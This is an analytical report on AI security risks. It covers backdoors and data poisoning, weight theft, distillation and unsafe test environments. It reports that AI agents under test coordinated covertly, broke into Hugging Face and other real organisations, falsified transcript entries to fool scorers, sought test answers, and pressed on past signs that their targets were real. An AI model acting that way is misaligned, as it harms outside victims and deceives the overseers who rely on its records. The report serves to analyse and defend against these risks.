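Reading every example helps only if the reader can recognise the bad ones. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, a model came to favour a chosen subject even after filtering had removed every mention of it. The attack still worked when a different model rewrote all the examples. The harmful signal apparently doesn't depend on particular words, so neither a list of banned terms nor a careful human reader can be relied on to find it.

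A developer that doesn't know which model generated a batch of examples, or who controlled that model, has good reason to leave the batch out, even if the text looks fine. This is practical in post-training because there are few sources and the developer usually has a contract with them.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it began to behave as though it were living in the 19th century. When asked about recent inventions, it might mention the electrical telegraph, even though the training examples contained nothing about telegraphs. The model had apparently inferred what kind of speaker would use those names and imitated that speaker on other subjects.

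An attacker could use this effect deliberately. In another experiment, the researchers wrote 90 biographical details that fitted Adolf Hitler, such as a taste for Wagner's music. Each detail was harmless and could have described many people. A model fine-tuned on them adopted Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects. A reviewer checking the examples one at a time would have had no good reason to reject any of them.

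The researchers also produced backdoors whose trigger and harmful behaviour were both missing from the training data. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When a prompt set the year as 1984, when the first film takes place, the model switched to the murderous goals of the original character. It had combined the new training with information about the films from its earlier training, so searching the new data for suspicious triggers would have found nothing.

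These were small fine-tuning experiments, and commercial post-training uses much more varied data, which might weaken such effects. The experiments don't show how often a full training process would produce the effects. But they are a reason for developers to examine a dataset as a whole and ask what sort of person or situation the examples have in common.

A more direct check is to train two copies of a small model, one with the new batch of data and one without, and compare their answers on unrelated subjects. This would probably have revealed the model that answered as if it were in the 19th century. Since *Phantom Transfer* worked on several families of models, a small trial model may also pick up a bias intended for a larger one. The check is much less useful against a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know.

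### Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to get through its most dangerous period safely. He acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since leading the field gives the company more influence over other developers' safety practices but also speeds the field up.

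The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", according to a passage quoted in Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Alignment here means making the model's behaviour match human intentions. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where NDTV reports that it gave the reason as stronger protection against the theft of weights and intellectual property.

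Early checkpoints are valuable, which helps explain why Anthropic would improve security before a training run rather than during it. If the security work finished six weeks into a 12-week run, the less secure system would already have handled half-trained checkpoints. Moving a large job to a more secure cluster partway through would also be difficult.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect algorithmic secrets. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees, some of them senior, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved, mainly from the teams responsible for pre-training, reinforcement learning and running the models.

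The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei described this number as typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. The total is a weak measure of the danger Anthropic faced, because it doesn't separate trivial issues from serious ones or show how many affected the training systems. But if Amodei is right, developers that haven't made a similar search probably have thousands of unfixed issues.

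Mathur reports that Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own, written with Claude's help. This reduces the risk of an attack like the one that reached Mercor through LiteLLM. However, a private replacement lacks the many outside users who may notice a flaw in a popular library. Anthropic would also need reviewers that don't depend on Claude.

### Whether the delay is worth its cost

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is about a third of the four-month spread that Ho and colleagues found among the top models. The net delay should be shorter, since smaller-scale research continued and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far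 from all)" of the lost time.

If stealing the weights would bring a rival forward by *t* months, a delay of 1.4 months preserves more of the lead than it gives up only if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 1.4/*t*. That threshold is about 15 percentage points for a rival nine months behind and 35 for a rival four months behind. The comparison is rough, because a delay makes Anthropic lose ground to every rival, while a theft might help only one. It also leaves out the benefit of better alignment and the harm a thief could do with the model. The restricted clusters will protect later runs too, so one delay may improve security for several years.

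Outsiders can't check most of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. It also notes that the delay was presented as a risk in the prospectus and, after the shares began trading, as evidence of safety leadership. It accepts that something was probably postponed, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risks. A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's training run would face the same lack of information and would have no prospectus to consult.

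Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to the Indian news agency IANS. He didn't publish a test that outsiders could use to check whether the company had reached its standard. The claim would be much easier to judge if Anthropic stated which security level the new clusters meet and an independent assessor confirmed it.

### A 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next

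Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable successors. Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The wait is meant to keep a flawed or subverted model from damaging its replacement. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that models which help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reports. Developers also have less time to find such flaws than they used to. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of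 the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI.

Fourteen days is enough to run many automated tests but probably too short to find a backdoor with a rare trigger, which could stay hidden through months of ordinary use. The proposed 60 to 90 days would give testers more time, but they would still miss any trigger they didn't think to try.

The restriction exempts work on security, alignment and safety, which a model can start as soon as Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. This makes sense because a more capable model may find faults that its predecessors missed. But a subverted model assigned to security work could overlook the weakness that its attacker intends to use. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and that the essay doesn't specify whether anyone will check or publish a record of what the model did during the 14 days. Even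 a record kept inside the company would be useful. If testers found a fault on day 20, engineers could use the record to identify which security code they needed to review before the next run.

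## Testing a model before release

Developers test a model partly to find damage left over from earlier stages. Even accurate tests miss backdoors with rare triggers, but an attacker who can falsify the results may get a compromised model through with flaws that any competent tester would have noticed. The test environment is also a target, because it gives access to a nearly finished model, often with its safeguards switched off, and to the tools and network connections that the tests need. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into the systems of real organisations during tests.

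### Altered results

Suppose a developer restricts any model that completes at least half of 400 hacking tasks. A new model completes 212, or 53 percent. An intruder changes 13 of those passes to failures, which brings the score just under 50 percent, and the developer releases the model without restrictions. Running the test again on 400 fresh tasks probably wouldn't expose the change. The new score would usually fall between about 48 and 58 percent by chance, so a three-point difference from the altered score would look normal. Rescoring the original records would work better because the same records should give the same score, but only if the records are genuine.

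A model can falsify those records. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models as agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym when hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they checked, some entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run.

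All the false entries found were small in scale. The 7 percent figure comes only from agents that had used an unauthorised message board, so it isn't a rate for tests in general. The agents' written reasoning showed that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, but a false entry misleads anyone who relies on the transcript.

A genuine transcript can mislead a reviewer too. When Anthropic later ran several kinds of monitoring software on transcripts of its own incidents, the monitors that reviewed the model's reasoning after a run missed the most worrying case because they accepted the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that could block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour.

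If the developer finds false results before release, it can repeat the tests for far less than the cost of training. After release, it can withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall published weights.

### Leaked test questions

A model that has seen a test's answers can pass without the skill that the test is supposed to measure. If a share *q* of the questions has leaked, and the model would answer a share *p* of them correctly on its own, its expected score is about

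*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*

A model that would score 40 percent on unseen questions scores 55 percent if a quarter of the questions have leaked into its training data and it answers all of those correctly. Testers could correct the score if they knew how much had leaked, but usually nobody does. A leak makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous abilities, but it can make the model look safer than it is on a test of safeguards, because the model may have learned to refuse only the requests in the test.

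The ExploitGym benchmark shows how much a leak could inflate a model's score. Agents worked out the expected answers from material its creators had published, without solving the tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and its scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained an answer. A model that submitted copied answers to all 198 would have scored 22 percentage points higher without becoming any better at hacking.

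Some testers therefore keep their questions secret. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that measures models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The questions are hard to keep secret when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because every question passes through them. A tester needs either an agreement that the developer won't keep the questions or a steady supply of new ones.

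A stolen test set saves a rival little more than the work of writing one. It is more useful to someone who has poisoned a model's training data and wants to know whether the tests will reveal the poisoning.

### What outside testers can reach

Outside testers bring independence and a wider range of scenarios, but using them gives more people access to an unreleased model. What a thief could gain by breaking into a tester's systems depends on how the tester accesses the model. If the tester only sends queries to the developer's servers, the thief can't copy the weights from the tester's machines. The thief could still steal the tester's login credentials and use the model, perhaps without its safeguards. Testers often need these safeguards reduced to measure what the model itself can do.

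One tester may also work for several competing developers. Irregular, a security company that builds simulated hacking scenarios, tests models for many of the leading developers. The company says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it runs thousands of simulations or more before a release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. An attack that shut down its systems for two days could use up most of that time. The developer would then have to delay the release or decide on less evidence, and deciding on less evidence would turn a loss of availability into a security problem.

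### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident first appeared in training. In May, models in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal system, and some gained access to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed signs of both in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July didn't understand the significance of those signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed testing, and by the evening of July 8 the agents had a new message board.

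Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents obtained some private data and gained extensive control of Hugging Face's servers. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An OpenAI security alert on July 19 led the company to discover this the next day.

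OpenAI attributes the incident partly to agents that kept trying when a task seemed impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also says attempts to look up solutions were a primary cause, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the answers secret wouldn't have been enough to prevent the attack.

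The tests ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products or its usual monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the July version might have caught less. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the earlier warning signs or OpenAI's response, so the only evidence on those comes from OpenAI.

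After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. The company now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol in all tests where they use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

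### One tester and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. In the most serious case, the model reached several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Irregular had supplied the test environments. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

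In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the other three had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

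Meta's case became public about a week after Anthropic's first disclosure. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites people familiar with the matter who said that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The News. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Separately from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also reported that models had reached the internet in Irregular's tests.

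Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, but did not say how many there were in total, according to The Record. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic, however, says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios. Ordinary security software flags nearly everything in a hacking test, because the logs are full of suspicious activity even when nothing has gone wrong.

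### Misconfiguration, model behaviour or outside attack

| Incident | State of the test environment | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Closed, but with flaws unknown to OpenAI | Worked together without permission and attacked outside systems |
| Anthropic | Internet left open by mistake | Discounted evidence that targets were real, or assumed that real targets were allowed |
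| Meta | Internet left open by mistake | Exploited a weakness in an outside service |
| Google | Internet left open by mistake | Entered real systems, then stopped, according to Google |
| UK AI Security Institute | Internet deliberately open | Acted against real people beyond the assigned task |

The last case is the clearest evidence that misconfiguration isn't the whole explanation, because the AI Security Institute, a government body, had given a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests afterwards, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it had resumed most of its testing, with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests.

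In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it later concluded that its models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and gave it stronger signs that the internet was real, it continued attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a similar test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

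Anthropic's internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so one good outcome can be luck. Google's report that Gemini stopped in all three cases would be more convincing if Google had rerun the tests in the same way and published the results.

None of these accounts describes an outside attacker directing the models. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance that separates such cases from attacks. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies count an event as a control incident only if neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to act. A backdoored model that does what its attacker wants is therefore excluded. Investigators may not be able to tell the two apart at first,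 because a backdoor can produce the same log as unwanted behavior that nobody planted.

OpenAI's agents often acted on one another's messages without checking who had authorised them, and one dropped its objections when another posted a go-ahead. An outside attacker with access to the message board might have been able to steer hundreds of agents.

### Harm that the two tests leave out

The Hugging Face incident passes the undermining test, because the agents also got into OpenAI's research systems. Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify, because Anthropic ran its model tests on dedicated machines with no access to sensitive internal systems, and other organisations suffered the harm. A developer that applied only the two tests might decide that a similar environment needed little protection. Developers should therefore record possible harm to outsiders separately, and treat any environment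 that lets a capable model reach the internet as critical for that reason alone.

The co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that government guidance has a similar gap because it addresses developers but not their victims. He counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, but the incidents support his point, since neither of the organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

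### How to judge a test environment

The most important question is what the test environment can connect to. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to block all connections by default except the one to the model, and to check this before every evaluation. In the prompt, testers should tell the model not to use the internet rather than claim that there is none. They should also confirm that each task has a solution. If a test needs other connections, US agencies recommend a short list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the agencies' voluntary guidance the federal government's most detailed on securing such environments.

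Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. A developer can limit the risk from internet access by running most tests offline and having the rest watched by someone who can stop them immediately.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. A contract should name who runs the test environment, who verifies its network before a run, who monitors the run and who has authority to end it. A developer should also ask whether the tester uses the same scenarios for other companies, and require a warning if one of those scenarios goes wrong elsewhere.

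Google's suggestion of signing test results helps only if the signed statement identifies what the tester examined. It should include hashes of the model's weights, the questions and the scoring code, so that nobody can test one model and release another. As with training data, a signature doesn't show that a transcript was accurate when someone signed it. The tester should therefore also keep a network log on a machine the model can't reach and compare it with the transcript.

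Finally, a second party should be able to repeat the test, which requires the developer to keep the exact model and environment. Repeating the test works well for common behaviour but often misses rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, a tester needs about 3/*p* runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. For behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, that is about 30,000 runs. A tester who did only 1,000 would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. A second tester with little time would learn more about rare failures by searching the first tester's complete records than by repeating the test.

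## Storing and serving the finished model

Theft of the finished weights from the servers that store or run them is the clearest case of a compromise that passes the rival-gain test, because the thief gets a working model without doing any of the earlier work. The developer still has its own copy and the service runs as usual, so staff may not notice the theft for months, and they can't undo it. RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports of leaks from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in 2024.

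### What a thief gains and still needs

To run the model, the thief needs chips with enough memory to hold it. Suppose the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The weights would fill 1.05 terabytes, which requires at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Two servers with eight such chips each would hold one copy and leave some room for users' conversations. An intelligence agency that wants the model for its own analysts could manage with a few such servers, while a company selling it to millions of customers would need thousands of chips.

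Training a frontier model takes far more chips than running one. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (2026) reports leaked remarks in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. If a stolen model needed 16 chips per copy, 16,000 chips would run a thousand copies. This is a rough estimate, because Huawei's chips differ from those in the example. But stolen weights are worth most to a rival that has enough chips to run a frontier model but too few to train one. Restricting chip sales limits how widely such a rival can use a stolen model, but it also gives the rival a stronger reason to steal one.

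The thief also needs to know the model's architecture and have engineers who can get the model running. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is much less information and many more employees need to know it. The engineers may have to make substantial changes to software written for one make of chip before it runs on another. A company that already builds large models has people who can do this, but a criminal group might have to hire such engineers or sell the weights to someone who employs them.

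If a rival nine months behind stole the model, it would catch up almost at once. It would start to fall behind again when the developer released its next model, but could slow this by training the stolen model further.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run them on other machines without most of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic described some of its own safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful information. A hosted service can also log requests and close the accounts of people who abuse it. The model's trained habit of refusing certain requests remains in the stolen weights, but the thief can weaken it with more training. Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that this may not take much data.

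### What RAND's levels require

RAND's 2024 study provides the framework that companies and governments now use to discuss weight security. It lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, which include stolen passwords, software flaws, compromised suppliers, physical break-ins and the recruitment of employees. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes, and some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give someone full remote control of a device. Strong protection against one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a bribed engineer can still steal the weights of a company with excellent passwords.

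Each of the five levels adds measures to the ones below it.

| Level | Examples of what it requires for weights |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Encrypt the weights where practical, control access and keep a log of it |
| SL2 | Keep the weights only on servers, and track every copy on the company's network |
| SL3 | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult; have two independent layers of security |
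| SL4 | Isolate the storage, limit its output with hardware, and protect the weights while in use; have four layers |
| SL5 | Store the weights on a completely isolated network and supervise everyone who has access; have eight layers |

Serving machines, like training machines, must decrypt the weights to use them. Level 4 therefore calls for confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

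Confidential computing could also protect a developer from the company whose data centre it rents. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic's safety policy commits it to withstanding corporate spies at the companies that host its weights, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that it probably couldn't. The post's conclusion is about what a cloud company's staff might be able to do, and isn't evidence that any of them has tried.

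The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others considered such a large cut unnecessary or unworkable. Interfaces that make the weights harder to copy reduce the risk of giving more people access.

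RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, partly because nobody had built some of the equipment it requires. Serving is a particular obstacle. Level 5 would keep weights off any outside network except in production, but a public service has to receive questions and send answers over the internet.

Level 3 is a more immediate goal. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack routes. RAND adapted the controls from a general NIST catalogue, so a security team will recognise many of them, and designed them so that a company could introduce them gradually over six to 12 months. A company that started when the report was published would finish between February and August 2027. It might train and release another frontier model before then, so it would need to decide which controls to introduce first.

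The plan is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. In 2024, RAND judged that eight of its 38 attack routes were probably infeasible for such attackers but feasible for leading state groups. A developer worried about foreign intelligence agencies would therefore need further protection even after introducing all 262 controls.

### The assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* (2026). A single company-wide rating is also hard to interpret, because a developer may guard its training cluster much better than the machines that serve its customers.

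Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, made a similar claim under her own name. Gupta quotes her in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* as saying that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considers that level well below what a developer would need to defend against a highly capable state such as China. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, also puts frontier AI companies at roughly level 3.

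The best supporting evidence is an August risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, as Gupta reports. It also said it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the required level. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, so this is strong evidence that Anthropic couldn't rely on stopping a determined state. It is weaker evidence that the company falls short of level 3, which covers insiders such as disgruntled employees, because Anthropic may have meant more capable insiders, such as an engineer working for a foreign government.

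In their reported replies, the companies didn't dispute the rating. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that defending them against states was a national security problem requiring cooperation with government. According to the Israeli news site ynet (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson also pointed to the delayed training run, the employees the company had moved to security work and strict limits on the computers used for development. The Greek news site Proto Thema reports that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

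ynet notes that the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. That is only mildly reassuring, because RAND says most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

In the week the assessments came out, US officials disclosed that the two companies had developed software that could break some of the encryption standards protecting financial systems and government communications, Gupta reports. The officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. If a model can find such weaknesses, someone who steals its weights may be able to use it to find them too. Spies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. They could do the same with an encrypted copy of a model, but it would probably be out of date by the time they decrypted it.

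Better protection would slow the companies down. Rosen said it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. She wants the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. The two proposals are compatible. A developer can't easily tell whether level 4 would be worth the disruption without knowing what hostile states are attempting, and much of that information is classified. But even a well-informed company may move quickly if its rivals can, which is a reason to require better protection by law.

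### How long it takes to copy the weights

A developer can slow a theft by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. If a model has *P* parameters, each stored in *b* bytes, and the limit is *r* bits per second, copying it takes

*T* = 8 × *P* × *b* / *r*

seconds. At one byte each, 1.05 trillion parameters come to 8.4 trillion bits.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy the weights | Time to copy a one-page description of a technique |
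|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 23 hours | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 97 days | 0.04 seconds |

The page in the last column contains 5,000 characters, and no limit that allows useful work would delay it noticeably.

For weights, the stricter limit gives the developer more time to notice a theft. Suppose monitoring has a 5 percent chance of detecting the transfer each day. The thief then has about a 95 percent chance of finishing in 23 hours, but less than a 1 percent chance of finishing in 97 days. If the daily chance of detection is only 1 percent, the thief completes the slower copy about 38 percent of the time. A very stealthy intruder, with an even chance of staying hidden for two years, would complete it about 91 percent of the time. A limit is therefore much more effective when monitoring is good.

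The delay also reduces what the thief gains. If the leading companies are about four months apart, a rival that waits 97 days for the weights loses most of the advantage they would have given it. The thief can halve the wait by storing each weight in half a byte, but this usually makes the model slightly worse.

It is less clear whether a public service can operate under such a limit, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about it. Some said a developer could limit the output of machines holding the weights without much effect on legitimate use, while others said such limits were ineffective and harmed the service.

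By rough figures, both sides could be partly right. If each user receives 50 tokens a second and each token takes up about four bytes, 1 megabit per second is enough for 625 simultaneous users. A service with a million simultaneous users needs 1,600 megabits per second. An attacker could copy out the weights at that speed in about an hour and a half, so a single limit for the whole service would give very little protection.

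The developer could instead divide the service into 1,600 groups of machines, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit of 1 megabit per second. An intruder in one group would again need 97 days to copy the weights, or longer if users' answers took up most of the connection. But an intruder who controlled all 1,600 groups could take a different piece of the model from each and finish as quickly as before, so the developer has to keep a break-in to one group from giving access to the others. At RAND's level 4, hardware enforces the limit, because an intruder who controls a server's software could switch off a software limit.

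Some developers already use such controls. In May 2025, Anthropic announced protections that included limits on outbound traffic and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. It also said it would continue to improve the outbound controls and its defences against sophisticated insiders. OpenAI blocks internet connections by default to protect its weights and requires specific approval for each exception, according to Babel (2025), a Ukrainian news site citing the Financial Times.

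These measures don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold 1.05 terabytes. Level 4 therefore prohibits personal devices near the machines that store the weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can distil a model through ordinary access to the public service, without breaking in. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of doing this. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports Anthropic's claim that they created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such text gives the rival training data on how to solve a problem as well as the result.

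Anthropic said the companies bought access through resellers that spread requests across large networks of accounts. Anthropic detected the campaigns from the unusual volume, structure and focus of the prompts, and traced some accounts to specific researchers. In the same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese companies were using intermediaries to get around its restrictions. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

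Limits on individual accounts don't help much against such networks. At 100 questions a day, one account would need 438 years to send 16 million, but 24,000 accounts would need only about a week. A developer has to make fraudulent accounts harder to open and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Stricter identity checks would also inconvenience honest customers, who greatly outnumber the rival's researchers.

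How much the rivals gained is disputed. Anthropic says distillation can give a competitor powerful capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. If the average answer contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million answers would contain 16 billion tokens. That is far too few to replace pre-training, which can use trillions, but 16 million answers would provide 160 times as many examples as a post-training dataset of 100,000. On these figures, distillation would save a rival much of the work of post-training, but the rival would still need to build or obtain a capable base model.

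The dispute became more urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model good enough to alarm officials in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called distillation stealing. Transformer objected that nobody outside Moonshot knew how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' skill, and argued that access to advanced chips mattered more. Kratsios himself said Moonshot had trained Kimi on Nvidia chips that it had smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand.

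Training the same model with and without the copied answers would measure the gain directly, but only the accused companies can do this, and they have no reason to publish the result. The number of exchanges is Anthropic's own count, and it measures how hard rivals tried rather than how much they gained. Distillation probably passes the rival-gain test, but a developer can be much less sure how much a rival gains from it than from stolen weights.

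Computer Weekly points out that the American companies complaining about distillation face similar accusations themselves. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. This weakens the companies' moral case but doesn't change a security rating, because a rival still gains just as much from a model's answers.

The most reliable defence against distillation is to keep a model away from the public, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, though they can still steal its weights. Holding a model back can also reduce the developer's lead over competitors. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

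### Hostile inputs, exposed safeguards and altered software

Anyone with an account can send a public model hostile inputs, which are messages written to make it misbehave. The effect is usually limited to one conversation. It can last longer if the model acts as an agent, because the agent may delete a customer's files or send out private data before anyone intervenes. An attacker doesn't always need an account, since an agent may also read hostile instructions on a web page or in an email.

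A few kinds of hostile input threaten the model's weights. If a flaw in the serving software lets a message run commands on the server, the sender gains access to a machine that may hold a copy of the model. RAND's 2024 study lists this among its 38 routes of attack. At security level 2, the study suggests adding some private text before each user's message, so that an attacker can't predict the exact text the model receives. Level 3 adds software that looks for hostile inputs, and level 4 adds checks on the outputs. RAND's experts were very uncertain about how well many of these AI-specific defences work, which is a good reason to give the serving machines as little access to other systems as possible.

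Stolen weights can also help someone attack the original service. Failed attempts to get past the safeguards on that service leave records and may lead the developer to close the account. Someone with a stolen copy can try many variations of an attack in private and then use the most successful one on the original service. Weight theft therefore passes the undermining test as well as the rival-gain test.

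The thief could practise even more effectively with a copy of the classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. These may be much smaller than the model. At 1 megabit per second, copying a classifier with a billion one-byte parameters would take a little over two hours. A developer that limits outbound traffic only to protect its largest files might not notice. If it discovers the theft, it can train a new classifier fairly quickly, whereas replacing the main model could take months.

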